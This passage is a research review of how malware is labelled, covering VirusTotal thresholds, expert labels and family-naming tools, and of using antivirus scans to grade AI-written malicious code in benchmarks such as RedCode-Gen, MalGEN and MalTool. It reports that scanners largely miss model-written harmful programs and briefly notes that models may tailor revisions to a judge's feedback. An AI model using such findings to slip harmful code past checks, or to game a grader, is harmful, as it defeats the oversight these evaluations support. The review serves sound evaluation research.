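| No combined label | 10 |

Some papers used more than one method, so the numbers add up to more than 93. Two papers required as many as 40 flags. Papers that relied on trusted engines disagreed on which to trust. For example, only two of the five engines used in one paper were on another paper's trusted list. Zhu and colleagues found that researchers had usually picked their thresholds and trusted engines by hand, without testing the choice.

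Of the 115 papers, 104 took a single snapshot of the verdicts. A snapshot is fine if the combined label would have been the same on any other day, which depends heavily on the threshold. In an invented example, 65 engines scan a remote administration tool on seven consecutive days, and 63 never flag it. The table shows the verdicts of the other two.

| Day | Engine A | Engine B | Flags | Label at t = 1 | Label at t = 2 |
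|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | clean | 0 | benign | benign |
| 2 | flag | clean | 1 | malicious | benign |
| 3 | clean | clean | 0 | benign | benign |
| 4 | clean | flag | 1 | malicious | benign |
| 5 | flag | clean | 1 | malicious | benign |
| 6 | flag | clean | 1 | malicious | benign |
| 7 | clean | clean | 0 | benign | benign |

The two engines flip six times in total. At t = 1, the tool's combined label changes only four times, because Engine A adds a flag and Engine B drops one between days 4 and 5, which leaves the total unchanged. A researcher who took one snapshot at this threshold would have called the tool malicious on four of the seven days. At t = 2, the label never changes.

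Removing the hazards at t = 1 reduces the label changes but does not eliminate them. Engine A's flag on day 2 and Engine B's flag on day 4 both disappear the next day, so a researcher with daily scans could discard them. Engine A's flag on days 5 and 6 lasts too long to count as a hazard, so the label would still change twice.

The real files behaved in much the same way. At t = 1, 41.6% of Zhu and colleagues' files had both labels at some point in the year. At t = 2, only 3.1% did, because 5,623 files, or 39% of the collection, had a flag on at least one day but never two flags on the same day. The most common rule in the literature, t = 1, would label these files malicious or benign depending on the day of the scan.

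Combined labels were also fairly stable at higher thresholds, with fewer than 10% of files changing label at any threshold from 2 to 31. A combined label can change only when the number of flags crosses the threshold, and most files stayed well to one side of any threshold in that range. The share of files that changed label was 30% at t = 40 and 45% at t = 50, because the number of flags on many widely detected files moved back and forth across those thresholds.

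| Threshold | Always benign | Always malicious | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| t = 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
| t = 40 | 53.3% | 16.4% | 30.2% |

Labels were steadier still when a file counted as malicious if at least one of the nine reputable engines flagged it, with 1.8% of files changing label. The earlier test showed that these engines' individual verdicts did not settle quickly, but an engine can flip many times without changing the combined label as long as another of the nine flags the file throughout.

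### Stable labels can be wrong

The tool in the invented example is labelled benign every day at t = 2. If it is actually new malware that only two vendors have begun to recognise, that label is stable but wrong. To find out which thresholds gave correct labels, Zhu and colleagues went back to their small sets of known files: the disguised ransomware, the ordinary harmless programs and the obfuscated harmless programs.

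When the harmless files were ordinary programs, any threshold from 2 to 15 engines caught most of the ransomware with few false alarms. Engines hardly ever flagged the ordinary programs, so requiring a second engine to agree was enough to rule out the occasional mistake.

When the harmless files were obfuscated, no threshold worked well. To reach 95% precision, the team had to require between 45 and 55 flags, and they then caught at most about half of the ransomware. Counting only the nine reputable engines made little difference, since precision above 90% still meant missing about half of the malware. Many engines seem to flag files simply for being obfuscated, and requiring more engines to agree does not correct an error that most of them make.

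These strict thresholds also fall in the range where labels were least stable. At t = 50, nearly half of the files in the main collection changed label during the year. Zhu and colleagues measured stability and precision on different files, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a researcher with many obfuscated files cannot get labels that are both precise and stable just by adjusting the threshold.

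The 95% precision would not carry over to most real collections either, because ransomware made up 60% of the files in this test. Catching 60 of the 120 pieces of ransomware at that precision means about three false alarms among the 80 harmless files. At the same rates, a collection of 1,000 obfuscated files with only 50 malicious ones would give 25 correct detections and about 36 false alarms, a precision of about 40%.

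Evidence from hand-labelled files also supports a fairly low threshold in ordinary cases. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared thresholds on two hand-labelled sets of apps and found that thresholds of three to six gave the best Matthews correlation coefficient. This measure accounts for correct and incorrect labels of both malicious and benign apps, and is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random guessing. These thresholds fall within Zhu and colleagues' range of 2 to 15, though the two studies looked at different types of file.

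The scores in the Android study went up and down between July and November 2019. One set had only ten malicious apps, so the researchers could examine each one to find out why. One app had the same number of flags on both dates, but only because Zillya had started flagging it and Trustlook had stopped. For two others, VirusTotal's reports no longer included scanners that had correctly flagged them. A file can therefore lose flags even when no vendor changes its verdict.

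### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold also determines which malware ends up in a collection, and so what researchers can learn from it. Haque and colleagues labelled an app benign if no engine flagged it and malware if at least four did. They excluded apps with one, two or three flags as uncertain. They also counted how much of their malware would remain under stricter thresholds.

| Flags required | Malware samples left | Change from t = 4 |
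|---|---|---|
| 4 | 369,906 | – |
| 5 | 324,927 | −12% |
| 7 | 241,690 | −35% |
| 10 | 155,376 | −58% |
| 13 | 111,350 | −70% |

Raising the threshold from four flags to five removes one in eight malware samples, and raising it to ten removes more than half. Haque and colleagues regard four as a practical compromise that much of the earlier literature also uses. Their figures don't cover lower thresholds because the team had already discarded every app with one to three flags.

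In this table, apps that no longer qualify as malware leave the collection, and the number of benign apps stays at 638,475. Many researchers instead use a single cut-off and call everything below it benign. If Haque and colleagues had done so at t = 10, 214,530 apps with between four and nine flags would have joined the benign group and made up a quarter of it. Training a malware detector on that collection would teach it that apps with nine flags are harmless. Discarding uncertain files avoids this, but it removes some of the difficult cases a detector will face in practice.

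Discarding files with one to three flags does not remove every disputed case, either. Rabbit.exe, the loud prank program that the engines disagreed about, had at least nine flags, so the same rule would classify it as malware.

Malware in LAMDA from 2022 onwards tends to have relatively few flags, so applying a strict threshold such as t = 10 to every year would probably leave a collection weighted towards older, widely recognised malware. Haque and colleagues suggest that the flags are fewer because malware authors have become better at avoiding detection, or because vendors have changed their criteria. Vendors have also had less time to examine the newer apps.

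The apps that remain may also be easier to recognise. Haque and colleagues mapped the collection so that apps with similar features appear close together. The malware overlapped a good deal with the benign apps at a threshold of four to six, but stood further apart at ten or more. The map would look the same whether the strict rule had removed harmless apps with mistaken labels or malware that closely resembles ordinary software.

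To see whether doubtful labels were harming malware detectors, the team trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. They repeated this ten times, using malware with exactly four flags, then exactly five, and so on up to thirteen. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. These are the scores of one of the four, LightGBM, which makes its predictions by combining many small decision trees:

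| Apps tested | Malware with exactly 4 flags | Malware with exactly 10 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Same period as training | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The age of the apps had a very large effect, and the number of flags had little. Haque and colleagues conclude that the decline probably comes mainly from changes in the apps over time and less from doubtful labels. This fits the averages, but individual detectors were less consistent on the newest apps. XGBoost's score, for example, ranged from 0.35 with five flags to 0.11 with eleven.

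However, the experiment cannot show that the labels are correct, because the same rule labelled both the training apps and the test apps. Suppose many of the apps with four flags are harmless programs that display advertisements in an unusual way. A detector could learn to recognise that feature, flag similar apps in the test, and score well by reproducing the engines' mistake.

### Weighing votes instead of counting them

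A threshold gives every engine's vote the same weight, although some engines raise far more false alarms than others. An alternative is to weight each vote by the engine's estimated reliability. In an invented example, three engines each flag 80% of malicious programs, but one flags only 1% of harmless programs while the other two each flag 40%. Before the scan, a program is equally likely to be malicious or harmless.

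A flag from the careful engine multiplies the odds of malware by 80 (0.8 ÷ 0.01), and a clean verdict from it multiplies them by about 0.2. A flag from a hasty engine only doubles the odds, and a clean verdict from one cuts them to a third. If the engines make their mistakes independently, the odds for two different programs are:

Only the careful engine flags the program: 80 × ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 9 to 1 that it is malicious

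Only the two hasty engines flag the program: 0.2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 0.8 to 1, so it is slightly more likely to be harmless

A threshold of t = 2 gives the opposite answer for both programs. It labels the second one malicious but not the first, which is probably malware.

The difficulty is finding out how reliable the engines are. A researcher who has correct labels for a large sample of files can count each engine's mistakes. Without those labels, the researcher has to estimate reliability from the votes, for instance by trusting engines that tend to agree with the others. This estimate can be wrong if several engines share the same technology, because their agreement makes all of them look accurate.

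*Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) used machine learning to weight and combine vendors' verdicts. Zhu and colleagues criticise it for assuming that engines are independent, which conflicts with the clusters of near-identical engines they later found, and that verdicts become stable four weeks after a file reaches VirusTotal. The paper also had no files that the researchers had confirmed as malware without relying on the engines.

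The evidence against the four-week assumption is strong if stability means that no engine will change its verdict again, since the share of settled files had not risen by day 50. The assumption is more reasonable for a combined label, because even at t = 2 very few files changed label over the year. A weighted vote might be similarly steady if it gave little weight to erratic engines, but Zhu and colleagues did not test one. They showed that the weights could be unreliable, but not that a simple threshold would have labeled the same files better.

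Another weakness of thresholds is that VirusTotal keeps changing its list of scanners. Four flags out of 55 engines are not quite the same evidence as four out of 70, and the engines that join or leave may be good or bad. *Maat* (2020) argues that no fixed threshold can therefore stay suitable for long. Researchers would have to repeatedly analyse VirusTotal's reports by hand to find the best current threshold, and the paper aims to automate that analysis for Android apps.

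Automation would save a lot of work and let the rule change along with the scanners. But "best" has to mean best at reproducing labels the researcher already trusts. If those labels are out of date, or come from people with an unusually broad definition of malware, the rule will still be tuned to them.

### Advice for people who use VirusTotal

Zhu and colleagues recommend submitting each file on three consecutive days so that a researcher can spot hazards and remove them. This takes little effort and would help considerably at t = 1, where removing hazards cut the share of files that changed label from 41.6% to 14.3%. Raising the threshold to 2 cut the share to 3.1% without any extra scans, and doing both cut it to 1.8%. Three scans also cannot catch every hazard. The third scan will expose an odd verdict on the second day, but an odd verdict on the third day looks just like a lasting change.

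The team sees little benefit in collecting verdicts for months. They suggest a small threshold, above 1 and below about 15, provided that the harmless files are not obfuscated. If those files might be obfuscated, the team advises against a small threshold and thinks it may be better to rely on engines that have done well on obfuscated files.

However, an engine's record on one type of file may not apply to another. F-Secure, Comodo, AegisLab and Arcabit tended to follow other engines on Windows programs but lead them on Android apps. To choose engines well, a researcher needs files of the type being studied, with correct labels from a source other than the engines.

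## Do human experts give a better label?

Human analysts can provide labels that don't come from antivirus engines, but careful analysis is slow. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) cites an average of ten hours to fully analyse one unfamiliar piece of malware. At that rate, one person would need about 2,000 years of full-time work to analyse the malware in the LAMDA collection. Researchers who want expert labels therefore usually collect ones that security companies have already published, or ask analysts for quick judgements.

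### Labels from published reports

Security companies publish technical reports on malware they have investigated, often with a hash of each file, which is a short code that identifies the file exactly. For *AndroTruth*, researchers collected 278 reports and blog posts about Android malware. They accepted a report only if it named the family of at least one sample, gave that sample's hash, and contained enough technical detail for them to check the claim. Scripts helped find the reports, but people checked the family names because companies often use different names for the same family.

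When several reports covered the same sample, the team compared the names, dates and behaviour they described. If the reports were consistent, the team used the earliest one. The team started with 8,421 hashes, could not obtain the files for 245, and discarded four samples because they could not resolve conflicts between the reports. That left 8,172 samples from 187 families.

In one of those conflicts, Kaspersky assigned a sample to a family called Youzicheng, while IBM assigned it to Cookiethief. The team found no evidence that these were two names for one family, and the two reports focused on quite different behaviour. Both reports came from experts, and the team could not tell which label was right.

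Four unresolved conflicts among more than 8,000 samples do not show that experts almost always agree, because a conflict can only appear when two reports cover the same sample. Joyce and colleagues, who built a similar collection of 3,095 Windows samples, found no two reports that disagreed about a family. However, they had left out samples without a clear family name and did not count legitimate tools that attackers abuse, such as the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit, as malware families. These rules excluded much of the dual-use code that experts would be most likely to argue about.

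### Two tools with the same wrong answer

AndroTruth used expert labels to check ClarAVy, the tool that combines engines' outputs into family names, and a similar tool, AVClass2. Both named a family for 7,243 of the samples.

| Result | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Both tools match the expert label | 55.7% |
| Both tools give the same family, which contradicts the expert label | 25.4% |
| Both tools contradict the expert label, with different families | 7.8% |
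| Only one tool matches the expert label | 11.1% |

The second row, which the team calls "misleading consensus", contains 1,838 samples, or 25.38% of the total. The tools agreed on a name for about 81% of the samples, and for nearly a third of those, the name contradicted the experts. A researcher who kept only the samples on which the tools agreed would have kept all 1,838.

The tools agree so often because they work from the same VirusTotal reports, and neither examines the app itself. Suppose ten engines scan a sample from a new family of remote-access malware. Six give the name of an older family, three give a generic name, and one gives the correct new name. Both tools will probably choose the older name, and so would a third tool that used the same report. Their agreement shows that they combine the engines' names in similar ways, but it adds no evidence that the names are right, especially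 since some engines share technology.

The results fit this explanation. AVClass2 contradicted the experts on 43% of the samples it named, and ClarAVy on 37%. If their errors were unrelated, the two tools would have been wrong together on about 16% of samples, but they were both wrong on 33%.

Some of these errors are more serious than others. ClarAVy labelled 145 samples of Godfather, which steals banking details, as Cerberus, the older family it developed from. A vendor could reasonably treat the two as one family. Both tools also labelled about 200 samples of Ghostclicker as Hiddad, another family linked to adware. The team acknowledges that its figures combine probable mistakes with differences in how vendors divide malware into families.

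All these figures are about family labels, not how often engines are wrong about whether a file is malicious. Only 37 of the 8,172 samples (less than 0.5%) had no malicious detection according to both tools, so at least some engines nearly always recognised the apps as malware, even when the family name was wrong.

### Training a classifier on the wrong names

AndroTruth then measured how much the labels affect a classifier, a program that learns to recognise families from examples. It trained two existing classifiers, AndMFC and Meta-MAMC, on expert labels and on three kinds of antivirus label. Every test used other apps from the collection, with the expert labels as the correct answers.

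| Source of training labels | Accuracy, AndMFC | Accuracy, Meta-MAMC | Grouping score, Meta-MAMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reports | 96.7% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| ClarAVy | 59.7% | 60.3% | 87.2% |
| AVClass2 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 84.6% |
| Kaspersky's engine | 43.5% | 44.3% | 77.5% |

The drop from about 97% to 60% is large, but the test favours the expert labels. A classifier that has learned to call Godfather "Cerberus" is marked wrong on every Godfather sample, even if it recognises the family perfectly. As with LAMDA, the training and test labels come from the same source, so the 97% shows only that a classifier can learn to reproduce those labels.

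The grouping score measures how well a classifier puts samples of the same family together, regardless of what it names them. This score fell by only ten points with ClarAVy's labels, which means that much of the lost accuracy comes from naming. When the team kept only ClarAVy's fairly high-confidence labels, Meta-MAMC grouped the apps almost as well as it did with expert labels, but its naming accuracy was still 85%, compared with 98% with expert labels.

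Another test showed that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. The team replaced some of the expert labels with randomly chosen wrong families, matching ClarAVy's error rate, and Meta-MAMC still reached 92% accuracy. Accuracy was 87% when the replacements followed ClarAVy's usual confusions between families, and 62% with ClarAVy's actual labels. A classifier rarely learns one particular wrong answer from random errors, but if most Ghostclicker samples are labeled Hiddad, it will learn to call them Hiddad.

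### Testing the analysts

Researchers can measure experts' accuracy by giving them files already known to be malicious or harmless. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) did this with 38 experts from security companies and universities and 72 novices, who were students with some training in malware analysis. Each participant had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and nine harmless.

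The participants saw a report on each program but not its code. They could open up to 15 sections of the report, covering details such as the program's digital signature, its network traffic and the files it changed. They lost points for each section they opened that contained information, which encouraged them to decide on limited evidence.

The experts classified an average of 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly, or about 80%, and the novices 13.7. Guessing would give about ten. Nobody got all 20 right. Five experts had at least ten years of experience, and each made two or three mistakes. The study found no significant correlation between years of experience and the number of correct answers.

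Most experts got the same three programs wrong. One was a virus that infects other files. The other two were harmless: a component of the video game Fallout 4 and a keyboard-shortcut program that the researchers had written. The shortcut program has to intercept keystrokes, as some password-stealing malware does. For each of the other 17 programs, at least 70% of experts were right. A majority vote of all 38 experts would therefore have scored 17 out of 20, barely better than the average expert and worse than the best, who scored 19.

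On average, the experts misclassified 26% of the harmless programs and 15% of the malicious ones. This makes sense because an analyst needs to find only one clearly malicious behaviour to call a program malicious, but has to rule out every such behaviour to call it harmless. About half of the experts also overestimated their own accuracy, making more mistakes than the number of answers they had said they were unsure about.

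Aonzo and colleagues also tested whether misleading antivirus results would influence people. Five engines had wrongly flagged WinDirStat, a harmless program that shows what is filling up a disk. Among participants who looked at the engines' verdicts, 82% of experts still classified it correctly, but only a third of novices did. The researchers then removed every detection from the report on a piece of spyware. All 28 experts who checked the verdicts still recognised the spyware as malware, as did 80% of the novices.

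The experts' 80% accuracy is specific to this game. The researchers deliberately chose some difficult programs, and analysts with more time and access to the code would probably do better. But analysts often work quickly in practice too, and they may rely more on antivirus results, which only four of the game's 20 reports included.

### When the expert also looks at VirusTotal

Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018), in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, studied analysts in more ordinary conditions. They took the Windows programs that a security company received in one day and filtered out those that automatic methods could classify. Six of the company's malware analysts, with two to six years of experience, labelled samples of the rest. The analysts had each file's VirusTotal report and a record of what the file did when it ran, and could investigate further.

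In the first group of files, the analysts decided more than 95% of cases from the reports alone. They relied heavily on the number of engines that had flagged a file, and sometimes called it malicious only because more than half of the engines had flagged it. The researchers say this is not good practice, but note that they had asked the analysts to decide quickly.

An analyst who follows the majority of antivirus engines has only applied a 50% threshold to their votes, so using the resulting labels to test the engines would be circular. Published reports can have a similar problem. AndroTruth warns that the experts may have used some of the same antivirus tools it was evaluating. An expert label is more useful as an independent check if the analyst records the evidence behind it.

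The labels for harmless files were also less certain. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues had tangible evidence for the malicious verdicts, but classified a file as benign if it looked legitimate and showed no malicious behaviour. They acknowledge having no definitive evidence that these files are harmless. A hidden function might not have run during the test.

### Do experts agree about code?

People who grade a language model's output often have source code to read. Neither of these studies routinely gave its analysts source code, but *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (Bai, Jelodar and colleagues, 2026) did. Malware analysts independently read the source code of 200 samples, along with lists of the system functions each one used, and assigned each sample to one of ten categories, such as worm, ransomware or backdoor.

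Before discussion, the analysts had a kappa of 0.74, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 81% of samples if their first labels were distributed like the final ones. They then discussed the disagreements and excluded any sample they could not agree on. As with MOTIF, this makes the labeling task look more certain than it was.

Some of the disagreement may have come from overlap between the categories. An intruder's remote administration tool could be labelled a trojan because it pretends to be something else, or a backdoor because it gives the intruder access. Bai and colleagues recognised this overlap and treated the two categories as equivalent when scoring language models. Trojans and backdoors together made up 126 of the 200 samples.

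All the samples came from malware collections, so the analysts never had to decide whether a program was malicious, and the 0.74 does not measure agreement on that question. Agreement could be higher, because there are only two possible answers, or lower for a set of programs that included many dual-use tools.

Discussion can raise agreement between experts. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026), a study of tools that detect how malware has been compressed or disguised, two researchers independently labelled 5% of their malware samples, with a kappa of about 0.81. After discussing their labels, they classified a set twice as large and reached 0.94. Half of the larger set were the original samples, so part of the improvement may come from answers they had already discussed. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, but it may also have led both researchers to adopt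 the same debatable rule.

### Texts that divide experts and models

Experts may disagree mainly on items that are hard for everyone. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found evidence of this in political science. They recruited five experts with doctorates. Two judged whether passages from United Nations speeches treated climate change as a security issue, and three judged whether conditions attached to World Bank loans concerned fiscal policy. In each task, the experts labelled ten texts on which 13 language models had agreed most and ten on which the models had agreed least.

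Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on the first kind of text and 60% on the second. With two possible labels, people answering at random would agree about half the time. The study had only five experts and 40 texts, and the researchers chose extreme cases, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often experts agree on an ordinary text.

Clearer instructions helped in another task, where the three researchers judged whether advice given during Cold War crises was about an opponent's domestic politics. After they rewrote the definitions and added rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. They were relabelling the same texts, which may also have helped.

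None of these texts was code. The findings are most relevant to labelling the requests people send to a language model, because that task also involves reading a short text and applying a written definition. They are less relevant to disputes about what a finished program does, which analysts can often settle by running it.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. This could save experts a lot of time and may also work for requests for code, though the study did not test such requests. It would miss any item on which all the models make the same mistake. Similarly, reviewing only the *AndroTruth* samples on which AVClass2 and ClarAVy disagreed would have missed all 1,838 cases of misleading consensus.

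## Can antivirus scanners grade code written by AI?

Some researchers avoid the cost of expert review by sending AI-written code to VirusTotal and using the antivirus engines' verdicts as a grade. This is quick, and the model's developer has no control over the result. But vendors design their engines to protect customers' computers, and a model's code may look quite different from the malware the engines are built to detect.

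### RedCode-Gen's three scores

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes an early example, a test called RedCode-Gen. It has 160 prompts, 20 for each of eight categories of malware, such as ransomware, trojans and adware. Each prompt describes a Python function that the model has to write.

The test gives each model three scores. The first is its refusal rate. For the second score, GPT-4 acts as a judge and rates each answer from 0 for a refusal to 5 for code that contains everything in the description. The third is the share of answers that a vendor on VirusTotal flagged as malicious. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in this table, but their scores show how much the three measures can differ:

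| Model | Refused | Judge's accuracy score | Flagged on VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 69.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 65.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 11.3% | 49.4% | 4.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30.6% | 49.4% | 0.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The refusal rate measures how often a model refuses to write the code. The judge's score measures how closely the code follows the description, so it is evidence of harm only if the description is itself harmful and the judge reads the code correctly. The VirusTotal score measures whether any engine flags the code as a threat. DeepSeekCoder and CodeLlama-13B scored equally well with the judge, but vendors flagged seven of DeepSeekCoder's answers and only one of CodeLlama-13B's.

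When Guo and colleagues let the models test and revise their code, DeepSeekCoder's score from the judge rose from 49.4% to 79.4%, while its VirusTotal score stayed at 4.4%. The models received the judge's scores and comments during this process, so the rise may partly reflect revisions tailored to the judge.

Guo and colleagues took the low VirusTotal scores as a sign that AI-written malware is much less malicious than human-written malware. However, their results don't include human-written malware in the same form, so the engines may simply be bad at detecting malware in short Python programs. The engines flagged six of GPT-4o's answers (3.8%). It could be that only those six were harmful, or that all 111 answers that satisfied the judge were harmful and the engines caught about 5% of them.

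### Harmless or unrecognised?

In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) scanned finished programs instead of source code. They asked eight AI models for programs that would carry out malicious tasks. Of 1,920 attempts, 977 produced a program that could run. On average, between 3.8% and 7.1% of antivirus engines flagged a program, depending on which model wrote it. No engine flagged 447 of the programs (46%), although 37 flagged another. By comparison, an average of 48% of engines flagged each app in Hurier and colleagues' hand-verified set of Android malware.

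These averages are shares of engines, whereas RedCode-Gen's VirusTotal scores are shares of answers that were flagged. The comparable figure for MalGEN is 54%, far higher than any model's score in RedCode-Gen. Engines may detect harmful code more easily in finished programs, or they may be more likely to flag finished programs whether or not they are harmful.

A program that no engine flags may do little harm, or it may do harm that the engines don't recognise. Saha and Shukla argue for the second explanation. They ran the programs on isolated machines and compared the programs' behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Every program showed at least three of the catalogue's broad tactics. But the most common behaviours included collecting information about the computer and listing its files, which a help desk's remote administration tool might also do. An automated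 analysis also found signs of ransomware in about a third of the programs, which is more worrying.

The team also tested seven classifiers trained to recognise malware from its behaviour. They flagged between 63% and 76% of the AI-written programs as malicious. Their precision was 67% to 80%, so the test must also have included harmless programs, though the paper does not describe any. If half the test programs were harmless, the classifiers flagged the AI-written ones two to four times as often as the harmless ones. A flag is therefore some evidence of malicious behaviour, but the classifiers can still make many mistakes.

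It is also uncertain whether the 530 programs with at least one flag are malicious. Obfuscation was common, and many engines flag obfuscated files even when they are harmless. Scans of harmless programs built in the same way would show how many flags to expect from harmless code, but the published VirusTotal results cover only the programs meant to be malicious.

### Checking what the code does

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by finding out what a program does before scanning it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with small programs that AI agents use as tools. An automated check ran each program and accepted it only if it carried out the intended malicious behaviour, such as encrypting files or sending private data to a stranger's server.

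VirusTotal flagged none of these 1,300 programs, even though the team still counted a program as flagged if just one engine detected it. It flagged only four of another 1,300 that included the same kinds of behaviour in an otherwise useful tool, and none of 1,147 harmless code repositories. Its overall accuracy was 31%, about what a scanner that never flagged anything would have scored.

This is strong evidence that the engines did not recognise the code. A vendor might reasonably ignore the more debatable of the 13 behaviours, such as responding slowly or searching a settings file for passwords, but the engines also missed all 100 of the stand-alone programs that encrypted files. For programs like these, a clean verdict gives almost no information about whether the code is harmful. Researchers would also need to scan human-written malware in the same form to find out whether the engines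 are worse at detecting AI-written code.

Scanning a file again later can also help. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a Mac program that no engine flagged when it reached VirusTotal on 18 October 2025. Analysts confirmed that it stole data. Three engines flagged it nine days later, and eleven did by 28 October. A rise like this suggests that the engines had missed something, though vendors may also copy one another's flags. If the number of flags doesn't rise, that is weaker evidence that the file is harmless, since an iPhone file that stole Adobe passwords still had no flags after more than two weeks.

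### Why engines miss new code

Koc and colleagues describe VirusTotal as relying mainly on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, and on reputation. A program that a model has just written has no reputation and may not match any signature. The Mac program fits this account, since the engines began to flag it only after it had circulated for some days.

The type of file also matters, though engines are not equally weak on all source code. Some evidence comes from Code Insight, a service VirusTotal launched in April 2023 in which a language model explains what a file does. According to VirusTotal (2023), the model receives only the file's contents and not the engines' verdicts, so its conclusions can be compared with theirs. SC Media's *RSAC 2024* (2024) reports results that a Google strategist presented after more than 650,000 analyses. Code Insight and the engines disagreed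 on more than 25% of files in PHP, a language for websites, but on fewer than 4% of scripts in PowerShell, a Windows language, although both kinds of file are uncompiled. The engines also missed 41% of the scripts that Code Insight identified as exploiting known security flaws, though VirusTotal's staff had not checked all of the model's analyses.

Sometimes the harmful code is outside the file being scanned. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) describes a finance skill for AI agents that no engine flagged. The package contained almost no code, but it included instructions for users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. A model's answer could be harmful in the same way.

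Models also return unfinished code. In MalGEN, 248 attempts failed because the code was malformed or incomplete. An engine would probably give the same clean verdict to half a remote administration tool, a refusal and a working tool that it did not recognise. That verdict would be correct for the unfinished tool, which cannot yet do anything, but it would not show that the model had attempted the task or that a competent user might be able to finish the code. None of these studies measured separately how much incompleteness lowers detection.

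### Flags on harmless code

Antivirus engines can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. VirusTotal gives the example of a script that nine engines flagged as malware, although it only installed Postman, a tool for software developers. If a model had written this script in response to a malicious request, the script would have counted as a successful attack under any threshold of nine detections or fewer.

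A larger test of Code Insight used 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal received for the first time on 18 October 2025. At least one antivirus engine flagged 67 of them, while Code Insight flagged 164. Microsoft later confirmed that its engine had flagged 30 of the 67 by mistake. A rule that labels a program malicious when any engine flags it would have been wrong about at least those 30, or about 45% of the programs it labelled malicious. ClamAV flagged three more as cracked software, which was correct under its own policy, though Quintero and colleagues found nothing inherently malicious in them.

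Code Insight also makes mistakes. It flagged a component of Hopper, a legitimate program for analysing software, because the component kept a channel open and accepted commands. The model described this behaviour accurately, but its verdict was wrong because the component is supposed to work that way. Nearly 100 of Code Insight's detections had no flags from any antivirus engine, and these ranged from real malware to adware and game cheats. Quintero and colleagues give no accuracy figure for all 164, and VirusTotal has an interest in showing that its own product works well.

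Code Insight has particular trouble with careless programming. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reports that the model marked 1,408 of 17,845 projects for connecting AI models to outside tools as probably designed to be malicious. When the author checked some of them by hand, he found security researchers' demonstrations and tiny example programs without basic protections. The model had classified such bad mistakes as deliberate. AI models write insecure code too, so an evaluator who used a scanner like this could record ordinary bugs as malware.

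Adding scanners can increase false alarms. Hu and colleagues combined VirusTotal with five tools that look for risky or malicious code. The combination caught most of the malicious programs that VirusTotal had missed, but it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories.

Dual-use code may have no agreed label for a scanner to match. Koc and colleagues discuss a skill that openly offered to control a web browser and get past checks that block bots. The registry rated it malicious because it could enable abuse, even though the person installing it might not be a victim. Koc and colleagues compare the skill to a hacking tool or a potentially unwanted program, and argue that a registry can reasonably refuse it even when malware scanners find nothing.

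### What a scan can still tell an evaluator

Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared scanners with human judgement in *After the Party*. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 agent skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. The team weighted the sample to represent the 276 skills it came from, and estimated that VirusTotal caught 25% of the skills the reviewers flagged and that about half of VirusTotal's flags were correct. A scanner based on a language model caught 61%, and 67% of its flags were correct.

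The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, including risks to privacy or money. This standard is broader than malware, so VirusTotal scored lower for missing problems that its engines do not check for. The same would happen in an evaluation of AI-written code if the evaluator defined harm more broadly than antivirus vendors do.

Engine verdicts can still be useful as a second source of evidence. Most of the engines do not share the weaknesses of a language-model judge, which might accept code because it looks convincing. If several unrelated engines identify an answer as the same kind of malware, an analyst should examine it, even if the judge rated it harmless.

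Scans can also show whether antivirus software would stop the program, and for that purpose a low detection rate is bad news. If most of the GPT-4o answers that satisfied RedCode-Gen's judge were working malware, GPT-4o's VirusTotal score of 3.8% would mean that nearly all of that malware got past the engines.

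## How do benchmarks decide which requests are malicious?

Somebody has to read each request and decide whether it is malicious, or take that decision from another source, because a request contains no program for an antivirus engine to scan.

### Where the labels come from

In their review of thirteen collections of malicious-code requests, Young and Moody found that the creators had obtained their labels in very different ways. Four of the collections show the range:

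| Collection | Requests | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | The authors' own judgement |
| MCGTest | 406 | The origin of the code behind the request, mostly GitHub repositories |
| CySecBench | 12,662 | Language models that wrote and filtered the requests |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,559 | Services that list malicious websites |

AdvBench decides for itself which requests are harmful. This works well enough for blatant requests, but the collection doesn't show whether other people would have judged the same requests harmful.

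MCGTest bases its requests on malicious code found by searching 21,959 malicious-code repositories on GitHub, along with examples that AI models had written. Whether a request is labelled malicious therefore depends on whoever first classed the code as malicious. Turning code into a request can also lose the detail that made the code harmful. For example, an intruder's program might become a request for "a tool that shows another computer's screen", which a help desk could also send.

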